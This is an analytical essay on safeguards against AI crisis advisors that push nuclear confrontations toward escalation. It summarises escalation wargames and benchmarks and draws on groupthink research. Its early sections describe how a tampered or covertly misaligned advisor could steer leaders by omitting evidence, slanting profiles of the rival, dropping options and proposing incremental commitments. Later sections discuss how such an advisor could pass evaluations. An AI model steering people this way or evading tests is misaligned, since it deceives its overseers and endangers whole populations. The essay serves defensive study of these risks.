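# Institutional safeguards against AI advice that pushes a crisis toward escalation

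## How an AI advisor could push a crisis upward

Crisis decision support means giving a government's leaders information, predictions and options during a confrontation with another state that could lead to war. A small group makes the decisions: the president or prime minister, the foreign and defence ministers, and the heads of the armed forces and intelligence services. A much larger staff supports them. Analysts condense information from satellites, intercepted messages and embassies. Country specialists judge what the rival's leaders want and how they will react. Military planners and diplomats draft options, lawyers comment on them, and someone estimates what could go wrong. The leaders mostly see the end product, a few pages or a short briefing, and may have only hours to act on it.

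An AI advisor is an AI system that gives decision-makers assessments, predictions or options but does not make the decisions itself. Staff can use it to summarise intelligence, describe the rival, draft options and estimate risk. These tasks come long before any order to use a nuclear weapon, and governments are now using AI for them. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, found that the Pentagon was concentrating its use of AI on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and giving nuclear operations lower priority.

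### AI in crisis staffs today

The CIA already uses AI to help summarise intelligence and describe foreign leaders. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, announced that analysts would get AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgments, the short conclusions at the head of an assessment. He added that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). That separation is hard to maintain, because key judgments are often all that a busy minister reads, and whoever drafts them has already chosen which reports matter. Ellis also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as the work of AI alone. The agency also has a chatbot that plays foreign presidents and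 prime ministers and answers analysts' questions in their place, according to a New York Times article carried in The Star as *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025).

In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit commissioned Scale AI to build a planning system called Thunderforge. Its first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, whose regions include China and Russia. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the military wants software that can summarise large volumes of information, draft operations plans, play out courses of action in automated wargames and compare their risks. One system would both write the options and assess them. Defense One (2025) reported that spring that Indo-Pacific Command planned to bring it into Pacific Sentry, an exercise that helps to certify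 the command's forces as ready for combat. The US Department of War also lists an AI effort called Project Grant, which is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The wording is vague, but planning how to put pressure on a rival is part of a crisis staff's work.

The fullest record of use comes from the American air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Central Command relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merged radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and generated courses of action for strike units. Klare (2026) recounted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, praised Maven for replacing the "eight or nine systems" that commanders used to consult. Accounts differ on what Anthropic's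 language model Claude did inside Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) described it as an interface that connects other modules and makes no targeting recommendations of its own. A Wall Street Journal report, cited by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, also listed intelligence assessments and simulated battle scenarios among Claude's uses.

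Defense One also described the human process around the software. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets and a list of sites that nobody may strike. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on consequences, the plans staff turns the database into a war plan, and the operations staff writes the orders. Humans must still select every target. But somebody can object at each handover, and Maven is attractive because it shortens several of these stages.

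Targeting in a war against a state without nuclear weapons differs greatly from a standoff between two nuclear powers, so these cases show AI's capability and habitual use more than they show how it would advise leaders in a crisis. The habit appears to extend to the president. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reported that in October 2026 the senior minority members of two House committees questioned President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations and asked for a closed-door briefing on document retention, vendor contracts and cybersecurity. Retention matters because without a record of a leader's questions and the model's responses, nobody can later trace how the advice changed from one day to the next.

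A leader may not know that an AI advisor is present. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, argued that assessments made with AI outside the nuclear system can enter nuclear planning without being labeled as such. Shanahan wants staffs to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. International statements about human control of nuclear launches do not cover the use of AI in these earlier assessments. The models also change quickly. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, and Kane and Chaudhry argued that its capacity to evaluate them has not kept pace.

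### Engineered escalation, error and bias

Engineered escalation is escalation that an AI advisor deliberately causes through its advice. The intent could come from someone who has tampered with the system, such as a foreign intelligence service or an insider, or from a goal that the system acquired in training without its makers intending it. No one has publicly alleged this about any of the deployments described above. The danger is a future one, and two better-known problems can easily hide it.

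One way an AI advisor could push a crisis upward is through honest error. On the first day of the Iran campaign, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show the change. Officials blamed human error, and Klare judged it unclear whether AI had played any part. AI can also get a fact right but misjudge its meaning. Agahi (2026) pointed out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that a system may correctly detect a missile launch but lack the political context to tell whether it is a threat. Mistakes like these have no consistent direction and can make a rival look more or less dangerous than it is.

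An AI model can lean toward force without having escalation as a goal. Because of what it learned from its training material, such a model recommends tougher action than the facts support across many kinds of case. Researchers can look for this by running models through simulated crises. The user's own views can also bias the advice. *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026) warned that AI may hand leaders back "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". A leader who already favours a hard line would then get hard-line advice, even if the system had no goal of its own.

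An error, a bias and a deliberate push toward escalation all look like a well-argued case for a stronger move to the leader reading the memo. If staff check the advice and find an error, they can correct it, and the advisor has no reason to repeat it. They can also measure a bias and adjust for it. But an advisor that is deliberately pushing toward escalation has a reason to pass the check and push somewhere else, which it can do without making a false statement. A safeguard that works well against error may therefore do little against deliberate escalation, and evidence that it works against one does not necessarily show that it works against the other.

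### Commitment tactics

Commitment tactics, which make a threat believable by removing one's own freedom to back down, are the moves most useful to such an advisor. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in 1960. A government can announce a public deadline, so that letting the date pass would damage its standing at home and abroad, or it can set up an automatic response that removes the later choice. These tactics are especially attractive between nuclear states, because a threat to start a war that could destroy both sides is hard to believe from a leader who remains free to reconsider.

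The logic works if the rival sees the commitment in time, can still retreat, and prefers retreat to war. Suppose State B's leaders count the loss from backing down as *h* and the loss from war as *w*, and believe that State A will carry out its threat with probability *p*. Their expected loss from holding out is *p* × *w*, so they back down when *p* × *w* is larger than *h*. If *w* is 100, *h* is 10 and *p* is 5 per cent, the expected loss from holding out is 5, and State B stands firm. State A then announces a deadline, which raises *p* to 30 per cent and the expected loss to 30. If *h* were still 10, State B would back down. But the deadline also forces State B's leaders to give way in public and on their rival's timetable. If that raises *h* to 40, they still stand firm, and the chance of war is six times what it was.

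State B can use the same tactic. Each government has a motive to commit first and leave the other with the last chance to back down, and the larger the potential catastrophe, the more confident each may be that the other will do so. Each may announce its commitment before learning of the other's, and a vow made at home is hard to withdraw after the rival has made one too. Once both have committed, each can choose only between humiliation and war. A government might survive that mistake against a weak opponent, but a war between nuclear states could destroy both.

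### State A and State B

An invented case shows how a government could escalate a crisis gradually. State A and State B both have nuclear weapons, but only State A has an AI advisor. State A suspects a military build-up on an island and claims the right to inspect cargo ships bound for it. State B, which supplies the island, rejects inspection. Over six days, the advisor proposes eight steps.

| Day | Step | The case for it that day | What becomes costly for State A |
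|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public warning | Private protests have failed, and words are cheap | Dropping the matter quietly |
| 2 | Naval patrols | A warning with no ships behind it looks empty | Leaving the area |
| 2 | Higher alert | Crews close to State B's navy need protection from surprise | Looking unready for war |
| 3 | Inspections | The patrols are in place, and the cargo is the point of the dispute | Letting ships through unexamined |
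| 4 | Public deadline | State B's captains are stalling | Giving talks more time |
| 5 | Advance authority to fire on ships | Officers enforcing a deadline cannot wait for the capital | Deciding on each shot centrally |
| 5 | Announced automatic response | Orders that State B has not heard of deter nobody | Answering an incident mildly |
| 6 | Visible strike preparations | Without them the automatic response looks like a bluff | Persuading State B that no attack is coming |

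Each step looks reasonable beside the one before, and competent human staffs have recommended several of them in real crises. Hardly anyone in State A's cabinet would have approved visible strike preparations over a cargo dispute on the first day, but by the sixth day they add little to what the cabinet has already ordered. The deadline, the authority to fire and the automatic response are commitment tactics. The patrols and the alert are dangerous because they put armed crews close together and give each side less time to interpret the other's actions. State B's officials read all eight steps as the settled intention of State A's government, and they have no way of knowing that an advisor has been choosing them.

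### Four ways to steer, and the safeguard for each

An advisor can steer a decision by choosing which evidence to include. Suppose that on day three State A's intelligence service holds two genuine reports. In one, a State B admiral swears never to submit to inspection. In the other, a State B diplomat asks whether a neutral country might do the inspecting. If a summary includes the admiral's statement and omits the diplomat's question, every sentence in it can be true, so checking it line by line won't reveal the problem. The proposed safeguard is to use competing, independent advisors, because a second advisor working from the same raw reports may include the diplomat's question. The Pentagon has the means to do this. According to Kane and Chaudhry, in May 2026 it raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. But advisors from different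 vendors may not be independent, and a second advisor adds little if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first, a problem called correlated error. Maven also fuses eight or nine information systems into one display, which removes some of the places where a commander might notice that two sources disagree.

How the advisor describes the rival matters as much. Concessions invite further demands if State B is an aggressor testing its opponent's nerve, but pressure provokes it if it is a frightened government protecting a supply line. The known facts will often fit either description. If analysts question a chatbot playing State B's president, a slightly harsher profile would affect every answer they get. The main safeguard here is a red team, a separate group that tests a plan by attacking it or by playing the rival. Officials who have spent an afternoon as State B's cabinet can report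 how State A's higher alert looks from the other side. A simpler safeguard is a devil's advocate, a person or system assigned to argue against the favoured plan.

An AI advisor can also push a crisis upward by leaving options off the list it gives a leader. A leader who may choose between doing nothing, setting a deadline and striking at once will probably set the deadline and feel that the choice was free, even though the list omitted neutral inspection and a private exchange of concessions. To prevent this, a government can require an analysis of the rival's exit options before it approves a step. An exit option is a way for the rival to stop or retreat on terms its leaders can accept; in the arithmetic above, it is whatever keeps *h* low. Before day four, State A's staff would have to write down what State B's leaders could tell their public the morning after they complied. If nobody can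 draft that statement, the deadline amounts to a demand for surrender.

Finally, the advisor can present each step to be judged on its own. Every row of the table is a modest change from the day before, but the last rows amount to a different policy from the one on day one, and no cabinet meeting ever chose it. Human review of cumulative risk is meant to catch this by having reviewers estimate how likely the whole sequence is to end in disaster, since small chances, repeated, add up to a large one. The reviewers have to be willing to stop a plan that has looked sensible at every stage, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that harder. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quoted on the Iran campaign, feared that human approval of targets could become "a mere formality". A cabinet on the sixth day of a nuclear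 crisis, short of sleep and facing its own deadline, would be at least as vulnerable to this danger.

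## What tests show about the crisis advice of AI models

Since early 2024, researchers have tested language models in invented international crises and recorded how far they escalate. In one of the first tests, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had copies of a single model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five models they tried escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes another 2024 experiment, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted easily when the scenario changed.

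### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne, who works at King's College London, then built a longer game for three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then produced a signal announcing its intention and an action that could differ from it. Both sides moved at the same time.

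The actions came from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 ranged from diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne scored each option, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions.

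No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was the return to starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. An advisor with the same habit would rarely propose the mutual concessions that let a rival retreat, which is one reason to require an analysis of exit options. By Payne's count, 95 per cent of the games reached the use of tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller weapons aimed at military targets. That count covers every choice at or above the tactical rung, including some threats against cities.

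Payne also examined 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). Commitment tactics depend on such threats making the other side back down, but the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them. Payne concluded that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance. The figures support a slightly weaker claim, because the other 73 per cent include turns on which the opponent stayed at the same level of escalation. GPT-5.2 issued 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them, although Claude's 34 threats succeeded at nearly the same rate.

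GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its matches against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won six of eight matches. Its median peak on the escalation ladder rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening the rival's cities and preparing to strike them). Judged only on the games without a deadline, it would have seemed the safest of the three models.

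The other models made the mistake of predicting GPT-5.2's actions from its past behaviour. Claude held a commanding lead on turn 11 of one 12-turn game and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before a nuclear attack ended the game. An AI advisor could misjudge a rival in the same way when State A's own deadline is about to expire.

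The game's rules produced some of the most extreme outcomes. Each nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved it up by one to three rungs. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through an accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. The scoring also favoured escalation, because the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded would normally lose ground.

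The games with deadlines also had harsher stories. In one, both sides were told that a nuclear attack was imminent and that success required taking decisive nuclear action first. In another, defeat meant the end of the government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders. Payne acknowledged that the design could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story.

A smaller experiment gives a reason to take these objections seriously. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) staged a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let the AI players set their own goals and write their own moves. The players avoided war, including in a version that gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war came only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version a few times and could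 not say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explained the contrast with Payne's results. If the goals were responsible, governments have a problem, because a state in a crisis usually wants to settle the dispute on its own terms and would probably tell its advisor so.

### Single questions, asked many times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a very large number of short questions instead of a long game. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and at Scale AI, the company building Thunderforge. Scale AI's researchers wrote in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions. The benchmark is meant to help people scrutinise how models could influence the people who make those decisions.

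Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each escalation question made a real nuclear-armed state the decision-maker and offered five answers: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

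Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of the escalation answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use, and nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. In 27 of the 28 possible pairs, the two models gave significantly different answers on escalation, which matters for any government that hopes to compare several advisors.

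Repeating a prompt also often changed a model's answer. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced a different recommendation. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of cases.

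Changing the country that the models advised had a larger effect than changing the wording of the prompt. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues did not call this a bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. For three models, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by 4 to 8 percentage points.

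Nuclear use appeared in under 2 per cent of answers but in 95 per cent of games, partly because a game contains many choices. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the scenarios and the rules. Another experiment shows how important the set-up is.

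In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against a rival that could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics, and it told the model that its leaders expected it to win. Touchent ran each scenario 30 times in each of four languages. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, the rates were 40 per cent and zero. Gemini Pro 3.1's rate also varied by language in that second scenario, from 53 to 13 per cent, but five other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

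Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which Claude Sonnet had to reason. With its side already winning, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. The same English prompt had led to a launch in only 40 per cent of runs without any instruction about reasoning, so adding an instruction to reason in English more than doubled the rate, though it had nothing to do with the crisis.

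GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the larger studies, and its results differ enormously.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | Nuclear use, by the study's own count |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A long crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | A crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five possible answers | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | The last move against a defenceless rival | 93–100% of runs |

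GPT-5.2's recommendations depended on the deadline, the reward for winning and the options on offer. All of these would also vary in a real crisis, so no single number in the table describes how the model would advise a real government.

An informal test suggests that newer models can be just as sensitive to details. The blog post *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes a scenario in which an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 of a country's civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy's civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5. The samples are too small to support much, but they raise the possibility that an AI advisor would treat the same facts differently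 depending on which country the rival is.

### Reducing escalation

If small changes can push a model toward force, others might hold it back. Elbaum and Panter tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) by rerunning the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game. Eight countries chose from 27 actions on each of 14 days, and each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear attack. A small model, Mistral-7B, played every country. It had little safety training, so Elbaum and Panter expected it to be harder to restrain than the models governments buy.

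They tried two kinds of change. The first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The second added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. One addition summarised research on escalation. Another told the model to think privately, before acting, about balancing its goals against the risk of an unwanted response, and a third told it to think about ways to de-escalate. They ran each version ten times.

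| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of escalation research | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the instruction to reflect on de-escalation, there were no nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work were premature. Their evidence comes from one model and one scenario, and the score does not measure whether the countries achieved anything, so a model that took no action would score well. Some escalation also remained, although the best prompt reduced the average score on the last day from 11.1 to about 6.5. Still, the effects are large for measures that cost nothing and need no technical skill, so a government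 that uses an AI advisor has good reason to try them.

These measures address a bias but offer much less protection against engineered escalation, because an advisor can write a thoughtful paragraph about risk and then recommend the dangerous step anyway. Claude did something similar in Payne's game without any hidden goal. On one turn, it acknowledged in its private notes that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, yet it threatened the rival's cities on the same turn. An insider with access to the advisor's instructions could also encourage escalation by adding a line about winning, as easily as an official could add one about de-escalation.

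### From playing a leader to advising one

The models in these studies made the decisions themselves instead of advising a person who would decide. In Payne's game the model's choice took effect at once, and in the benchmark it was recorded directly in a data file. Touchent called the model an advisor but still treated its answer as the decision. None of these studies measured whether a human leader would have followed the model's recommendation, and Payne's and Jensen's had no human participants to compare the models with.

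Researchers also cannot use a fixed list of answers to test whether an advisor leaves options out, which is one of the main ways to steer, because they write the list themselves. Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that their five answers left out private messages to the rival, consultation with allies and requests for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. The models tended to use it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Researchers cannot detect gradual steering with single questions either, because each question starts from a fresh situation. To detect it, they would have to let an advisor brief the same group of people for several days, give it more evidence than it could pass on, and compare its briefings with all the evidence it received.

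The scores also cannot distinguish a tendency to favor force from an intention to escalate. The models in these experiments escalated openly, often under rules that rewarded it, whereas an advisor with a hidden goal would try to look moderate when tested. Escalation scores, high or low, are therefore weak evidence of whether an advisor has a hidden goal.

Payne's results show that models can carry out a plan of this kind. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear options began, it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases. Its opponents did not adapt, although they could see its record. Bluffing was a legitimate tactic in the game, so we can infer little about motive from these results.

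### Testing an advisor before a crisis

Even for a simple fault, a government would find it difficult to test an advisor thoroughly enough in peacetime to trust its advice later. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that an advisor steers in fewer than one crisis in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 passes in a row, each in a realistic crisis that lasts several days. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a real crisis as in a test, but a model that can tell the two apart could pass every test and still steer in a real crisis.

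Matlin (2026) argued in the position paper *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame run with language models should inform crisis response without a safety case, a documented, auditable argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In Matlin's view, wargames can expose a system's failures, but passing one does not amount to a safety case. Matlin also warned that when a model both plays in a game and referees it, the same system determines what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. Thunderforge's automated wargames could have this problem if one model both drafts a plan and judges its outcome.

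AI companies have begun to write arguments of this kind about their own models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended, was unlikely to lead its models to cause a catastrophe. It considered severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely, and it judged the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts to be low. It said it could be wrong because its models might recognise evaluations more often than it believed, and because misalignment limited to certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. A nuclear crisis is a rare context with extreme stakes, and the change in GPT-5.2 under deadlines is an example of behaviour that ordinary testing could miss.

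METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

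The limited capability of AI models offers little reassurance about their crisis advice, because leaving a diplomat's question out of a summary takes no exceptional skill. That reassurance weakens with each more capable model, and the Pentagon's 30-day target leaves little time to repeat the tests. Testing can still screen out a model that recommends nuclear threats too readily or answers the same question differently when asked twice. But passing the tests doesn't prove that a model is honest, so the safeguards around it have to work even if it tries to evade them.

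## Groupthink and the evidence for its remedies

In 1971 the American psychologist Irving Janis published a list of remedies for groups whose members agree with each other too easily. The list includes competing groups of advisers, devil's advocates and time set aside to study the rival. An AI advisor that steers a government toward confrontation is a different problem. How far the list helps with it depends on what Janis thought goes wrong in a group and how well the evidence supports him.

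### Janis's model

Janis, in *Groupthink*, compared American decisions that had ended in disaster, such as the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with two that he considered successes. The people behind the disasters were highly able, but they belonged to close-knit groups whose members had come to value agreement so much that they stopped testing their plans. In Janis's account, members avoid disunity out of loyalty rather than fear of punishment, and this loyalty inclines them to believe that whatever the leader or the majority proposes is sound.

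Janis developed the idea of groupthink into a causal chain in his later books, and *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) diagrams it. The chain begins with cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group, which is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes more likely when the group has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred answer, it has no settled procedure for weighing options, and its members share a background and ideology. Stress also makes it more likely, especially if members see little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's or if a recent failure has shaken their confidence.

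These conditions produce a drive for agreement, which has eight symptoms. Members believe that the group cannot fail and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and see the rival's leaders as too evil, weak or stupid to negotiate with. They keep their doubts to themselves, take others' silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

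The group then considers too few options and too few of its own objectives, neglects the risks of its favourite plan, and does not reconsider the options it rejected. It looks for little information, favours facts that support its plan, and does not prepare for the plan to fail. Janis claimed that these faults make success less likely, not that they always lead to disaster.

He proposed nine remedies, many drawn from the practice of the two successful groups. One designed the Marshall Plan, which rebuilt Western Europe's economies after 1945, and the other, ExComm, advised President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis.

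- The leader asks every member to criticise the plan, and accepts criticism in return.
- The leader states no preference at the start.
- Several outside groups work on the same question under different leaders.
- Members discuss the plan with trusted colleagues in their own departments and report back.
- Outside experts attend meetings and challenge the core members.
- At least one member acts as devil's advocate.
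- The group spends a long session on the rival's warning signals and writes alternative accounts of the rival's intentions.
- The group sometimes splits into subgroups and then compares their conclusions.
- After a preliminary agreement, the group holds a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts.

Janis conceded that open debate could take too long in a fast-moving crisis and that outside groups increased the risk of leaks.

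### The Bay of Pigs

Janis's best-known case is the American attempt to overthrow Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, in April 1961. President Eisenhower had told the CIA to train Cuban exiles for an invasion, and Kennedy inherited the plan when he took office that January. The plan relied on four assumptions, all of which proved wrong: that the United States could hide its role, that a surprise raid by old bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that his army was too weak to dislodge a small brigade, and that ordinary Cubans would rise up in support. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bay of Pigs Invasion*, 25,000 Cuban troops were waiting when 1,511 exiles came ashore. In three days of fighting, 140 exiles died and Castro's forces captured nearly 1,200.

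Several people who knew of the plan thought it was a mistake, but their objections had little effect on the group's discussions.

| Person | What they thought or knew | What reached the group |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Schlesinger, White House aide | Strongly opposed; wrote a memo to Kennedy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk | By his own account, "a few timid questions" |
| William Fulbright, senator | Opposed | A speech, after which Kennedy moved to the next item |
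| Dean Rusk, secretary of state | Opposed, according to his memoir | Nothing; he told Kennedy privately |
| Chester Bowles, Rusk's deputy | Strongly opposed | Nothing; Rusk did not pass it on to the group |
| Edward Murrow, head of the US Information Agency, and Roger Hilsman, Rusk's intelligence chief | Strongly opposed | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Robert Kennedy, attorney general | Knew of Schlesinger's objections | Nothing; he told Schlesinger not to push them further |
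| Lyndon Johnson, vice president | Thought the plan could not succeed, according to Rusk | Nothing; he attended none of the meetings on it |

Janis called Rusk a mindguard for withholding the three outsiders' objections. Rusk wrote that he had reported Bowles's opposition to Kennedy. Both accounts can be true, because a president can know of an objection that his advisers never discuss. But if Rusk was right, Kennedy knew that at least four people opposed the plan, and their silence in meetings cannot fully explain his decision. He also had political reasons to go ahead. He had campaigned on being tougher on communism than Eisenhower, and if he cancelled the invasion, disappointed exiles would tell the press. Another possible explanation is that his team had worked together for less than three months. *Beyond Groupthink* ('t Hart, Stern and Sundelius) includes a chapter on whether this "newgroup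 syndrome" fits the case.

The CIA's role in these meetings is the closest parallel to an AI advisor's. The agency supplied the facts about Cuba, designed the plan and judged its chances. Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but he let CIA officials rebut each doubt immediately instead of asking whether others shared it. According to Janis, none of the advisers questioned the agency's assumptions about Castro's strength.

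Kennedy had also ruled out American air support. CIA and Air Force officials accepted that limit because they expected him to change his mind if the invasion ran into trouble. Whether or not anyone intended it, approving the small operation would soon put him under pressure to approve the larger one he had refused. When the exiles were losing on the beach, Kennedy held to his limit and accepted the defeat.

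### Tests on historical decisions

In an early test of Janis's theory, published in 1979, the psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed public statements by leaders in five of Janis's cases, three that Janis blamed on groupthink and two that he did not. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reported that the results supported two of Tetlock's three predictions. Leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simply and praised their own side more, but did not disparage their opponents more. Tetlock suspected that public statements were a poor guide to what leaders thought of their opponents. Such statements are also only indirect evidence of what happened in the meetings, since a government that has just launched an invasion has reason to simplify the issues in public.

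Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested whether the way a government makes decisions is linked to how a crisis ends. They examined 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973, checked each for the seven defects in Janis's model, and had outside experts rate the outcomes. Crises with more defects tended to end worse for American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that the study had relied on incomplete sources for the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19. If so, the scores for the other 18 may be even less reliable. Herek, Janis and Huth defended their work in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

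In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), the political scientists Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow built on the study of the same 19 crises to look for the sources of the defects. They found that faulty decisions were associated with leaders who were not impartial, a lack of methodical procedures, overconfidence in the group, closed minds and pressure to conform. Two of Janis's conditions, similar backgrounds and a recent failure, showed no such link. For *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), they studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 and had 21 experts rate the outcomes. The group's structure and its handling of information were both related to the outcomes, while stress and time pressure mattered very little. This suggests that a fast-moving crisis is not a good reason for a government to abandon its procedures.

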